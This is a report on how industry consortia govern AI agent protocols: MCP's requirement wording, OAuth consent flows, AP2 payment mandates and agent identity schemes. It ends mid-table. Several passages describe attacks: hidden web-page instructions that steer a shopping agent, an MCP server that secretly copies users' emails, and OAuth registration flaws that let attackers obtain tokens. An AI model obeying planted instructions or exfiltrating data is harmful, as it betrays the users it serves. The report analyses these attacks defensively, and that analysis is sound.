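# Industry Protocol Consortia and the Governance of AI Agents

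## What protocol consortia are and how a voluntary specification comes to bind

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as calling software tools or buying goods. To do this, it has to exchange messages with other systems using a shared set of rules, called a protocol. A specification is the document that sets out those rules and marks which are mandatory and which are optional. Companies wrote almost all the protocols that agents now use, and consortia maintain the most important ones. A consortium is an industry-led body that writes or maintains specifications without formal recognition from any government. Nobody has to follow these specifications, at least at first, but they can settle matters that look like public policy, such as what a user has to agree to before an agent acts.

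A shop that wants its customers' AI assistants to look up and cancel orders can set up a server, a program that offers these two functions as "tools" under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A customer's agent application connects and requests the list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it takes. The AI model reads the list and decides that the customer wants to cancel an order, and the application sends the call. The application determines whether the customer sees anything between the model's decision and the cancellation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the specification, states that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call and that applications "SHOULD" present confirmation prompts. The rules for the shop's server are stricter,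 since it "MUST" validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise what it sends back.

Existing law also applies to this transaction. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies where the agent handles personal data, and a company that relies on a person's consent must be able to demonstrate it. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. EU payment law requires strong authentication of the payer and, for online payments, ties it to a particular amount and payee. These laws don't specify whether the customer must see one prompt per tool call or one per session, which message carries the customer's permission to the shop, how the agent identifies itself, or in what form either side records the exchange. Protocol writers have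 to decide these details for a protocol to work, and they often do so before any legislator has considered them.

### Who writes the specifications

*No Standard for Standards* (Biddle, 2017) classifies technology standards by how they come about, and *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) applies its classes to agents. Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), have official recognition. Accredited bodies must be broadly representative, and at the international level participation is by country (Consortium Standards Bulletin, 2019). In ISO, for example, each country sends its recognised national standards organisation. Consortia do not have to meet these requirements and have more freedom to decide whom they admit. The remaining class is the single-promoter standard, which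 one company develops and promotes alone. MCP began this way at Anthropic, and a consortium took responsibility for it about a year later.

Many computing standards come from consortia. In *How Many Standards in a Laptop?*, Biddle, Woods and White (2010) identified 251 interoperability standards in a single modern laptop and traced 44% of them to consortia, 36% to formal bodies and 20% to single companies. The count gives a minor connector the same weight as a core networking standard, so it shows how common each source is but is a poor measure of importance. Bucknall and colleagues use a broad category of consortia that includes both the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The IETF, which oversees most internet protocols, has no members and lets any interested individual take part, while companies pay for tiers of membership in the AAIF.

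The AAIF is now the main consortium for agent protocols. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced it on 9 December 2025 with three contributed projects: MCP; goose, an agent framework from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents project-specific instructions. The launch announcement by the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists 49 members, eight of them in the top, "platinum" tier: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three more projects joined in 2026: agentgateway in June, Agent2Agent (A2A) in August and Agent Router in September. Membership reached 247 organisations by 13 August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), and 305 by 22 October, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The newcomers include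 Visa, Alibaba and the US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Despite this growth, the eight platinum members still appoint all but one of the governing board's members.

MCP covers only one of the jobs that agents need protocols for. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared package downloads, GitHub stars and commit activity as of 19 November 2026. It found that developers had largely converged on MCP for access to tools and on A2A for communication between agents. For identity and delegation (a user's grant of limited authority to an agent), it found many competing approaches and no clear winner. Edwards heads two companies, Authrty and cheqd, and belongs to an identity consortium's working group on agents, so he or she has a stake in the subject, but the comparison uses public data. It also found that the specifications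 with the most announcements behind them were often not the ones in wide use. This is a reason for caution about figures such as the "over 150 organizations" in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), which counts backers, not working deployments.

| Function | Protocol | Author | Steward in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic, November 2024 | AAIF, since December 2025 | De facto standard |
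| Agent to agent | Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google, April 2025 | AAIF, since August 2026 | Leading protocol for this function |
| Agent to agent | Agent Communication Protocol | IBM, March 2025 | None of its own | Absorbed into A2A |
| Payment | Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Visa | Commercial backers, little proven use as of February 2026 |
| Identity | Web Bot Auth | Cloudflare | IETF working group | Most downloaded identity effort; standard still in preparation |
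| Discovery | AGNTCY | Cisco | Linux Foundation | Overlaps with discovery functions inside MCP and A2A |

There are more payment protocols than the single row suggests. Google published one in September 2025, as did OpenAI together with the payments company Stripe. The assessment of Visa's protocol comes from the *Agent Protocols Tech Tree*, a visual guide from Harvard's Library Innovation Lab whose author calls it a "whiteboard sketch". In the identity row, Web Bot Auth lets a website verify which agent is making a request, but not whom the agent acts for or what that person authorised.

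### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The capitalized words in the MCP specification follow definitions that *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) set out for the IETF's documents. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but the implementer must first understand and weigh the full implications. MAY marks an optional item, which one vendor can include and another can leave out, but their products must still work together.

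An application that cancels the customer's order without a confirmation prompt can therefore conform to MCP if its developer had a reason for leaving it out. The developer does not have to write the reason down or show it to anyone.

Bradner also restricted the use of the strongest words. A specification may use MUST only where systems need the rule to work together, or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. A confirmation prompt does not qualify on the first ground, because the application sends the server the same message whether or not the user saw a prompt. Whether it qualifies on the second depends on how often an unconfirmed tool call goes wrong, how badly, and whether avoiding the harm justifies interrupting the user each time and ruling out agents that work unattended. A consumer-protection agency and a company that sells agents could look at the same evidence and disagree. MCP's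 maintainers chose SHOULD, which was a policy decision even though it looks like technical drafting.

The rest of the specification contains similar decisions. Under the July revision, summarized in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers MUST now offer a way for others to discover their supported versions, capabilities and identity. Clients, the part of the agent application that talks to the server, only SHOULD identify themselves with each request, so a shop cannot count on knowing which agent software is contacting its server.

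The use of lower-case "must" also makes it unclear what the specification requires. In the overview, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) lists as a key principle that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", which is much stronger than the SHOULD in the text on tools. But the same page gives "must" its defined force only in capitals, and states that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. Leiba (2017), *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, does not fully settle whether the principle is binding. It says that an uncapitalised "must" keeps its ordinary English meaning, but that text without any of the key words can still be normative, meaning that it forms part of what an implementer has to follow. In a dispute over an unwanted cancellation, the customer's lawyer could cite the principle and the vendor's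 lawyer the SHOULD. The ambiguity remains in the next revision, from July 2026, from which Bucknall and colleagues quote consent principles in the same uncapitalised form.

### From draft to binding rule

Publishing a specification obliges nobody to follow it, but it gives others a fixed text to build on. MCP's publication process has become more regular. The maintainers froze the July 2026 revision as a release candidate on 21 May, published the final version on 28 July, and have since announced on the Model Context Protocol blog that they will publish two releases a year. They also require the conformance suite to contain a matching test scenario before a standards-track change can become final (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). This requirement probably favours rules about messages over rules about people, since an automated test can inspect a message far more easily than it can establish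 that a user understood a prompt.

Reference code extends a specification's effect to developers who never read it. Most of them install a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library that handles the protocol for them, and whatever the library does by default becomes the practical rule. Updated official SDKs in four programming languages came out on the same day as the July revision, and Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main SDKs at close to half a billion a month. Mistakes and disputed choices spread the same way. In April 2026 the company OX Security disclosed that the official SDKs passed a launch command from a configuration file straight to the computer's operating system without checking it. Every server built on those SDKs inherited the behaviour, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. Anthropic's position was that MCP assumes a trusted configuration and that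 safeguards are the application developer's job, so the SDKs had also spread a choice about who carries the risk.

Then large platforms adopt the protocol, and it becomes harder for others to stay outside. OpenAI, Anthropic's direct competitor, began supporting MCP across its products in March 2025. By the AAIF's launch that December, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, and the foundation counted more than 10,000 published servers. Bucknall and colleagues cite a later estimate of over 70,000 potential servers in February 2026, but this can't be compared with the count of published servers to calculate a growth rate. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes that common protocols spare businesses from building a separate connection for each combination of agent and tool. Each new adopter also makes the protocol more useful to the rest. At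 this point MCP is a de facto standard, a specification that most of a market follows although no authority requires it. A shop can still refuse to use it, but most of its customers' assistants will then be unable to reach it.

Contracts and certification add an enforceable obligation. For example, all the technical parts of HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, existed by the late 1990s. But Bucknall and colleagues found that it remained in use mainly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. Elsewhere it stayed voluntary and spread slowly. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default.

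Public authorities are usually the last to rely on a specification. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Legislators and regulators also refer to ISO standards in laws and regulations, though ISO does not write its standards as regulation. Even without legislation, a court can treat a widely followed standard as evidence of the care that a reasonable company takes.

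An official mandate is a poor substitute for adoption. In the 1980s the main rival to the internet's TCP/IP protocols was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which ISO and the predecessor of the ITU's standards arm developed through national delegations. The European Community, IBM and other large vendors endorsed it. TCP/IP had working code and a fast-growing user base. By the early 1990s many of the committees writing OSI standards were coordinating by email over TCP/IP, the official mandates had faded on both sides of the Atlantic, and OSI had almost disappeared as a deployed system. OSI's complexity was part of the reason, so the case does not isolate the effect of adoption, but it does show that government backing could not save a standard that few people were using. MCP has the users, but it has mostly yet to become binding through contracts or law. Bucknall and colleagues raise the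 possibility that large enterprises or government agencies could someday require certification of critical MCP servers.

### Architecture as regulation, and its limit

Joel Reidenberg argued in 1998 that the design of information systems imposes rules on their users much as law does, and called these rules "lex informatica". Lawrence Lessig made the idea widely known a year later in the book *Code*. In Lessig's scheme, which the Library Innovation Lab applies to agents, four forces regulate what a person does: law, markets, social norms and architecture, meaning the built features of the environment. Protocols are part of architecture, which can make an act impossible or laborious, whereas law mostly penalises it afterwards. Under MCP, for example, a server may list only the tools that the caller's access token permits. (An access token is a string of data that lets software use an account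 within stated limits, which are expressed as labels called scopes.) If the customer's token has no scope for cancellations, the server leaves the cancellation tool off the agent's list, and no one has to forbid its use. Bucknall and colleagues draw on Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, to argue that if setting standards involves making decisions in the public interest, it matters who sets them and how.

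The Library Innovation Lab goes further, arguing that protocols are especially important for agents because there is little else to regulate. An agent needs only a model, a simple control loop and some tools, and capable open models run on a private computer. Since there is no central operator to instruct, the best way to regulate agents may be to make some kinds easier to build than others. This argument is persuasive for ordinary developers, who take the easy route, but weaker for anyone with a motive to avoid a rule, because someone who can build an agent at home can also leave out the protocol.

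A protocol governs only what passes through it. An agent that operates the shop's website through a browser, clicking as the customer would, sends no MCP messages, so nothing in MCP applies to it. A protocol also doesn't govern what happens at either end of a connection. Under A2A, agents publish their capabilities but need not reveal their plans, tools or instructions. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protects each company's independence but makes it harder to verify what an agent did or to assign liability. The paper similarly notes that MCP can describe a tool and how to call it without guaranteeing that the call is authorised or safe. It was written mostly by people at Microsoft, a platinum member of the AAIF, who have no obvious reason to understate what the AAIF's protocols achieve. One unofficial MCP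 server for the email service Postmark worked properly through fifteen versions and then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. A server can do this while every message it exchanges with the agent complies with MCP.

Some protocol writers accept this limit openly. The IETF's AI Preferences group is preparing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content for purposes such as training. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group does not try to enforce those preferences, authenticate the software that collects the content, or check whether AI companies have followed the preferences.

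## How agent protocols record a user's consent

When a customer connects an AI assistant to a shop account, the shop needs evidence that the customer agreed. MCP uses OAuth for this, an existing framework that lets one piece of software use an account held elsewhere without receiving the password. Payment protocols add a signed statement of what an agent may buy. Other software can check both kinds of record, but neither shows much about what the person understood, partly because the specifications leave most of the consent screen to developers.

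### The OAuth flow

OAuth has four roles. The user owns the account. The client is the software that wants access, here the assistant's application. The resource server holds the account, here the shop's MCP server. The authorization server logs the user in, asks for approval and issues access tokens, and either the shop or another company can run it. If the customer wants the assistant to look up an order and has never connected it to the shop, the process under MCP runs as follows:

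1. The application contacts the shop's server without a token. The server refuses and replies with the address of a document that names its authorization server. It should also name the scope that the request needs, for example "orders:read".
2. The application looks up the authorization server and obtains a client ID, which identifies the application.
3. The application generates a one-time secret and opens the customer's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the client ID, the scopes, the server that the token is for, a fingerprint of the secret, and a redirect address, where the application will wait for the answer.
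4. The customer logs in, sees a consent page and approves.
5. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a temporary code.
6. The application exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. The secret belongs to a technique called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which stops anyone who intercepts the code from using it.
7. The application attaches the token to each request. The shop's server checks that the token is valid, that it is for this server, and that its scopes cover the request.

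The customer makes the whole decision in step 4. After that the shop receives only a token, which carries the permission but not the conversation that led to it. If the token includes a scope for cancelling orders, the assistant can cancel any of the customer's orders, and the shop's server cannot distinguish a cancellation the customer asked for from one the model wrongly inferred the customer wanted.

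### What MCP requires and what it leaves to developers

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, makes authorization optional. Servers that support it and communicate over the web SHOULD follow the specification. Servers that run on the user's own computer SHOULD NOT follow it, and instead take their credentials from the local environment.

For those who follow it, the strictest rules concern exchanges between programs. A client MUST name the server the token is for, both when it sends the user to the consent page and when it collects the token. The server MUST reject tokens issued for any other server. Without this rule, a malicious server could use a token it received from an agent to access the same user's account elsewhere.

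The rules become less strict as they get closer to the user's decision. Clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need, and servers SHOULD tell them which those are. If the server does not, the client SHOULD request every scope in the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal, but keeping it short is up to the server's developer. If a shop lists scopes for reading orders, cancelling orders and editing the account, the assistant could ask for all of them when the customer only wanted to check a delivery date. The specification does not cover how to implement the authorization server, which produces the consent page.

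The strongest language on consent is in the draft overview for the July revision by Model Context Protocol, which states that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". This "must" is in lower case and has the same uncertain force as the principle on tool calls. The page's only capitalised instruction on consent is that developers SHOULD build robust consent flows. The draft also drops a principle from the November 2025 overview by Model Context Protocol (2025) that users must approve any "sampling" request, in which a server asks the user's AI model to generate text. The July revision deprecates sampling itself, but Model Context Protocol keeps deprecated features working for at least twelve months, so sampling will remain available for that time without the principle.

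| Matter | Force in the July 2026 revision | Can other software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Using authorization at all | Optional | Yes |
| Naming the server that a token is for | Client MUST | Yes |
| Rejecting tokens issued for other servers | Server MUST | Yes, by sending it one |
| Requesting only the scopes needed | Client SHOULD | Partly: the authorization server sees the request but not the user's task |
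| Explicit consent to, and understanding of, all data access | Lower-case "must" in the draft overview | No |
| Wording and layout of the consent page | Mostly unspecified | No, a person has to look at it |

### Registering an unknown application

The consent page has to show the user which application is requesting access, and that depends on the client ID from step 2. Traditionally, developers register an application manually with each service in advance. But MCP clients can connect to servers their developers have never heard of, and the IETF working-group slides *Client ID Metadata Document* list them among the cases where advance registration is impossible.

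MCP's first solution, in March 2025, was Dynamic Client Registration. The application sends its name and redirect address to the authorization server, which automatically returns a client ID. This works with any server, but an attacker can register under the name of a well-known assistant unless the server adds its own checks.

*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, July 2025) proposed another method, in which the client ID is a web address that the developer controls. At that address the developer publishes a small file with the application's name and its permitted redirect addresses. The authorization server fetches the file when the application first appears. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration*, the server MUST check that the ID in the file matches the web address and that the file lists the redirect address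 in the request. An attacker can copy a company's file but cannot publish the copy on the company's domain, and if the attacker uses the company's own ID, the server sends the authorization code to one of the company's addresses.

The November 2025 revision made these files the preferred method, and the July 2026 revision deprecated Dynamic Client Registration. The old method will stay in the specification until at least July 2027 because of the twelve-month minimum. Clients and authorization servers SHOULD support the new method but don't have to, so a server that doesn't change can still conform for now.

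The new method is also weaker for applications that run on the user's own computer. These receive the code at a local address, and the sample file in the specification lists two such addresses. The file proves who controls a domain but not which program is making the request, so another program on the same machine could present the same public client ID and listen at the same address.

### How registration works in practice

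*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was the first large test of these arrangements, published in May 2026, two months before the deprecation. The researchers used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP opening message, and 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. About 41% of these offered their tools with no authentication, 29% relied on fixed keys, and 30% (2,428 servers) used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

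The researchers could automate detailed tests only on servers with Dynamic Client Registration, which 1,118 of the OAuth servers advertised. They excluded duplicates, servers that failed to connect, 316 that had strict enterprise access controls, and some others, which left 119. They connected to each one with a standard coding assistant, recorded the traffic, and altered requests to see what the server would accept. They confirmed every reported flaw by hand, using their own accounts.

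All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 115 of them (96.6%) had a flaw in registration. Of these, 114 let an anonymous applicant register any redirect address. An attacker can register an application with a familiar name and a redirect address the attacker controls, then send the victim a link to the service's real consent page. When the victim logs in and approves, the authorization server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the process and holds the secret. The service's record of the victim's approval is genuine, even though the victim never meant to approve the attacker's application.

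The 96.6% figure applies to 119 servers, about 1.5% of the live ones, and not to MCP servers in general. The researchers selected these servers because they offered Dynamic Client Registration, the method that turned out to be the problem. They also left out servers behind enterprise controls, which probably excluded some of the better-protected ones. The attack works only if a victim follows a link and approves the request. But the result is strong evidence about Dynamic Client Registration as developers deployed it, and it supports the decision to deprecate the method.

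A careful user could sometimes stop the attack by noticing a strange redirect address on the consent page. Zhou and colleagues, who had to check the pages by eye, found that 72 of the 119 servers (60.5%) did not show the address there.

In one variant, the user sees no consent page. Many MCP servers act as intermediaries to another service, such as a document store, and use a single client ID there for all users. Once a user has approved that ID, the other service may set a cookie and skip the question next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the intermediary and send the user a link, and the other service lets the request through because of the earlier approval. Model Context Protocol (2025) warns that this combination lets malicious clients obtain codes "without proper user consent". Of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 passed users on to another service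 in this way, but the study did not report how many were vulnerable to this attack.

### Signed payment mandates

A scope can allow an agent to make purchases, but a shop or a bank usually needs to know which purchase and for how much. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this in "mandates", digitally signed documents that state what an agent may do. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for version 0.2 defines two types. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the payment companies how much the agent may spend, with whom and from which card or account.

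Each type of mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one specific purchase, and an open mandate sets conditions that a later purchase must meet. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. If not, they approve open mandates in advance. When the agent later finds a product, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The shop and payment companies then check these against the open mandates. The shop also signs the contents of the cart, and both closed mandates contain a fingerprint of that signed cart, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart.

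AP2 is stricter than MCP about the consent screen, which it calls a "trusted surface". The screen has to be "non-agentic", meaning that it MUST run on ordinary deterministic code without a language model, and all checks of mandates MUST run on such code too. A malicious product description might convince a shopping agent that a $300 pair of shoes costs $100, but it cannot change the result when a program compares two numbers.

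Mastercard developed a comparable framework, Verifiable Intent, with Google to work alongside AP2. Both are now part of the work of the FIDO Alliance, the consortium behind passkeys, a replacement for passwords. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the contributions on 28 April, and Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes the move as a transfer of ownership. A payments working group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing the specifications. A new group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how users delegate actions to agents in general. FIDO's members will review and change both contributions, so the eventual standard may differ from version 0.2.

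### Buying running shoes under $120

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to "buy running shoes under $120" and then goes out. The agent first has to turn this instruction into conditions that a program can check, and AP2 does not specify how. The price is easy, because a payment mandate can contain an amount range. "Running shoes" is harder, because AP2 defines no checkout mandate condition for a category of goods. The two conditions it does define are a list of permitted shops and a list of acceptable items, identified by product ID, though developers can define new ones. The agent would therefore probably search first and come back with, say, four shoe models from two shops.

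The consent screen shows these conditions, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar. This produces two signed documents. The open checkout mandate lists the four models, the two shops and a quantity of one. The open payment mandate sets the maximum, the permitted payees and the card. Both name the agent's key, so that another agent cannot use them, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. When the agent later finds a pair at $109 and signs the closed mandates, each party can check part of the transaction:

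| Party | What it receives | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Checkout mandates | This shop, model and quantity are on the approved lists, and the cart is the one that the shop signed |
| Credential provider (the wallet or bank that supplies the card details) | Payment mandates | The total is within the limit, and the user permitted this payee and card |
| Shop's payment processor | A payment credential tied to the cart | The credential covers this purchase |
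| Bank that issued the card | The transaction, possibly with a signal that an agent made it | The limit and payee, if another party passes on the payment mandate |

The agent MUST reveal only the parts of an open mandate that a check requires, so the shop learns only about the model the agent chose. If the shop is unsure it can meet the conditions, it can send the purchase back to the user for confirmation. Any party can also demand further authentication, as banks already do for online card payments.

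These checks establish that the purchase falls within the mandate, but not that the mandate matches what the user wanted. The user may have wanted trail shoes, or may have meant $120 before tax and delivery, while the payment limit applies to the amount charged. If the agent picked the wrong size and the user overlooked it on the consent screen, every signature will still be valid.

Hidden instructions on a web page can manipulate an agent before or after the user signs. After the user has signed, they can at worst push the agent towards the most expensive or least suitable of the four models, so this arrangement is safer than giving the agent a card number. Before the user signs, they could influence which four models go on the list. The consent screen is then the only protection, and it works only if the user knows enough about the products to notice something wrong.

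An AP2 mandate may not carry the user's own signature. AP2 allows a "trusted agent provider" model, in which the company behind the agent signs with its own key after the user approves. The documentation's sample open mandate uses a key labelled as an agent provider's. The same company may run the shopping agent, the consent screen and the wallet. A shop that accepts a mandate signed this way has proof that the company reported the user's approval, but must trust the company that the user did approve. This falls short of AP2's stated principle of "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user", at least where no separate user key exists. AP2 offers the mandates as evidence in disputes but leaves others to resolve those disputes and so decide who bears a loss.

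### Whether a recorded approval shows meaningful consent

Users tend to accept requests without reading them once the requests become frequent, which is called approval fatigue. For example, an agent that makes forty tool calls in an afternoon and asks for approval each time gives its user forty prompts to read. The consent record doesn't help detect approval fatigue, because clicking without reading produces the same token or signature as clicking after reading carefully.

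MCP's maintainers have treated the frequency of consent requests mainly as a matter of convenience. When an operation needs several new scopes, servers SHOULD ask for all of them at once, because asking one at a time degrades the user's experience. This is sensible, but each approval then covers more. Users are likely to be less attentive when requests are frequent and narrow, but they have less control when requests are rare and broad. The better compromise, which MCP permits but does not require, is probably to reserve prompts for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a cancellation, and to let an agent read an order without asking again.

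Scopes also accumulate. If an assistant with permission to read orders later needs to cancel one, under the July text the client should request a new token that covers both the new scope and those it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation justifies this on the grounds that an agent's task can run for a long time, span several systems and need more privileges as it goes on. The same revision documents how clients can ask for refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens without going back to the user. Both features keep long tasks from being interrupted, but they also mean that a permission the user gave for one cancellation in March can still be in force in June, unless the user revokes it or the authorization server lets it expire.

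AP2 allows standing permissions for payments as well. An open payment mandate can allow repeated use at intervals from daily to annually, or "on demand". It can also limit the number of uses and, as a separate condition, set a total budget, but neither is required. Someone who signs a weekly grocery mandate with a budget has made a fairly clear decision. An on-demand mandate with no limit on uses and a distant expiry date is closer to handing over the card, although version 0.2 treats both as valid.

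In workplaces, individual users may not approve anything. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a feature that lets an administrator authorize a connection to an MCP server once, after which employees inherit access. It relies on an MCP extension that, according to Model Context Protocol, is now stable and connects users at their first login without a separate OAuth approval for each application. This spares employees the fatigue of repeated approval requests and lets someone who may be better placed to judge the server make the decision. But the record then shows the organisation's consent rather than each employee's, and employees may not know which tools their assistant can reach.

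### Comparison with the legal tests

The law applies different tests to personal data and to payments. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a clear affirmative act. They must also be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Clicking "approve" on an OAuth page is an affirmative act, and the authorization server can record it as proof. The requirements that consent be specific and informed are harder to meet, because the regulation ties consent to specific purposes and a scope such as "orders:read" identifies only an operation. A page that lists only scopes would probably fail these requirements, even though it complies with MCP. An administrator's approval does not count as the employee's consent. Companies do not always need consent, since the regulation also permits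 processing on other grounds, such as when it is necessary for a contract.

Under EU payment law, a payer must consent to a transaction in the form agreed with their payment provider, and may consent to a series of payments. A signed mandate could meet this requirement if the bank's terms accept mandates. It fits less well with the rule that ties strong authentication to one amount and payee, because an open mandate may state a range of amounts and several shops. A bank could solve this by asking the user to confirm the final purchase, but the user would then have to be available. Even a valid record may not settle a dispute, because under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a provider's record that a payment instrument was used is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment.

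Under US federal rules on debit cards and bank accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. If the consumer gave another person the means of access and that person exceeded their instructions, the transfer still generally counts as authorised until the consumer notifies the bank. It is unsettled how this applies to a software agent, which is not a person. If courts treated the agent or its provider this way, a user whose agent bought road shoes instead of trail shoes would have made an authorised payment, and would have to seek a remedy from the shop or the agent's provider. AP2's mandates suit this test of authority well because they record the limits of what an agent may do. They are much weaker evidence under data protection law, where consent also depends on what the user knew when they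 agreed.

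## How agent protocols identify agents and the people they act for

A record of consent is of little use to a shop that can't tell who is presenting it. When an assistant asks to cancel an order, the shop may need to know which software is making the request, which company or person operates that software, and which customer authorised it. One credential rarely establishes all three. For example, a company might operate both a shopping agent that follows its customers' instructions and a crawler that copies product pages to train AI models. If both use a credential that establishes only the company's name, the shop can't admit the agent and refuse the crawler. If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the shop can't tell the agent from the customer.

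### One signed request, step by step

Websites have long identified automated visitors by their IP address and by the user-agent header, a line of text that gives the name of the program making the request. Both are weak evidence, because any program can send Chrome's user-agent header and an IP address may belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is replacing them with cryptographic signatures. As Flanagan points out, this work addresses a problem that the AI Preferences group left open, since a publisher's stated preferences are hard to apply to a visitor that nobody can identify.

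Suppose a customer asks an assistant, run by a company at assistant.example, whether a shop has a jacket in stock. Under the Web Bot Auth drafts, the request works as follows:

1. **Key.** The company has generated a pair of keys in advance. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own domain. This file is the directory.
2. **Request.** The agent prepares an ordinary request for the product page and adds the directory's address. It also states when the signature was made, when it expires, and which key to check it against.
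3. **Signature.** The agent signs these details together with the shop's domain, using the private key. Because the signature covers the domain, nobody can reuse it at another shop.
4. **Directory lookup.** The shop's server, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches the directory or uses a stored copy, and finds the matching public key.
5. **Check.** The server verifies the signature and rejects it if it has expired or if any signed detail has changed.
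6. **Decision.** The shop applies its own policy. It can serve the page, limit the number of requests, ask for payment or refuse.

The shop now knows that someone holding a key published by assistant.example sent the request within the last few minutes. It doesn't know what code is running, because an operator can use one key for several programs, and the signature contains no information about the customer. A signature that covers only the domain doesn't protect the rest of the request, so someone who intercepts it could attach it to a request for a different page of the same shop until it expires. To prevent this, the agent must include a one-time value and the shop must keep track of the values it has seen.

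The signature also doesn't show that whoever runs assistant.example is honest, because anyone can buy a domain and publish a key on it. A shop that doesn't know the domain learns very little from the signature and will probably rely on someone else's list of reputable operators.

### What the other designs add

In A2A, an Agent Card identifies an agent that offers a service. The agent publishes the card on its domain, listing its name, version, skills and accepted login methods. The card can also name the organisation behind the agent. The publisher may sign the card so that callers can detect tampering, but A2A doesn't require this. The calling agent may have no card, and A2A relies on ordinary web authentication, such as OAuth, to identify the caller and its user.

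Large companies already need to distinguish thousands of programs on their own systems. Many use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which gives each running program, or "workload", a name and a short-lived certificate after checking where and how it runs. This is the strongest available evidence of which software is acting, because it doesn't rely only on information the program supplies about itself. But the organisation that runs the program also runs the checks, so an outside shop has to trust that organisation. Another IETF group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), is working on ways to use such identities across systems.

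A workload's certificate has no standard place to identify the customer behind a request. *draft-singla-agent-identity-protocol-03*, an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed, would add one. A "Credential Token" would identify the agent, a "Principal Token" would record the chain of delegation from a named human, and a "Capability Manifest" would list what the agent may do. The draft treats SPIFFE as complementary, with SPIFFE covering a company's internal services while the new protocol covers its agents.

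Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, applies signed requests to shopping. The agent signs each request with a key listed in Visa's directory and marks whether it is browsing or ready to pay. It can also send data that helps the shop recognise a returning customer. Visa vets agents before it lists their keys, so the shop doesn't have to rely on the operator's assurance alone. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reports that Visa connected to ChatGPT in June under this protocol, so that agents could buy from about 175 million merchants. That figure does not show how many of those merchants check signatures.

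Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are an attempt to identify parties without a central directory. The holder of a DID controls it with cryptographic keys and needs no account with a particular company. Other parties can issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes a framework that applies this approach to agents. The identity-verification company Vouched donated the framework in March 2026. Each agent has its own DID, and the user delegates authority to it through a signed credential with explicit limits. A shop can check both without a prior arrangement with the agent's operator.

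The KYA-OS specification addresses every part of the identity problem, but its lowest conformance level accepts existing login identifiers. The requirements for DIDs, delegation credentials and a way to revoke them start at the second level, so a vendor can conform without offering any of these. Developers have also mostly chosen alternatives. Web Bot Auth, which Edwards found to be the most downloaded identity effort, uses neither DIDs nor verifiable credentials.

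| Design | Which software? | Which operator? | Who authorised it? |
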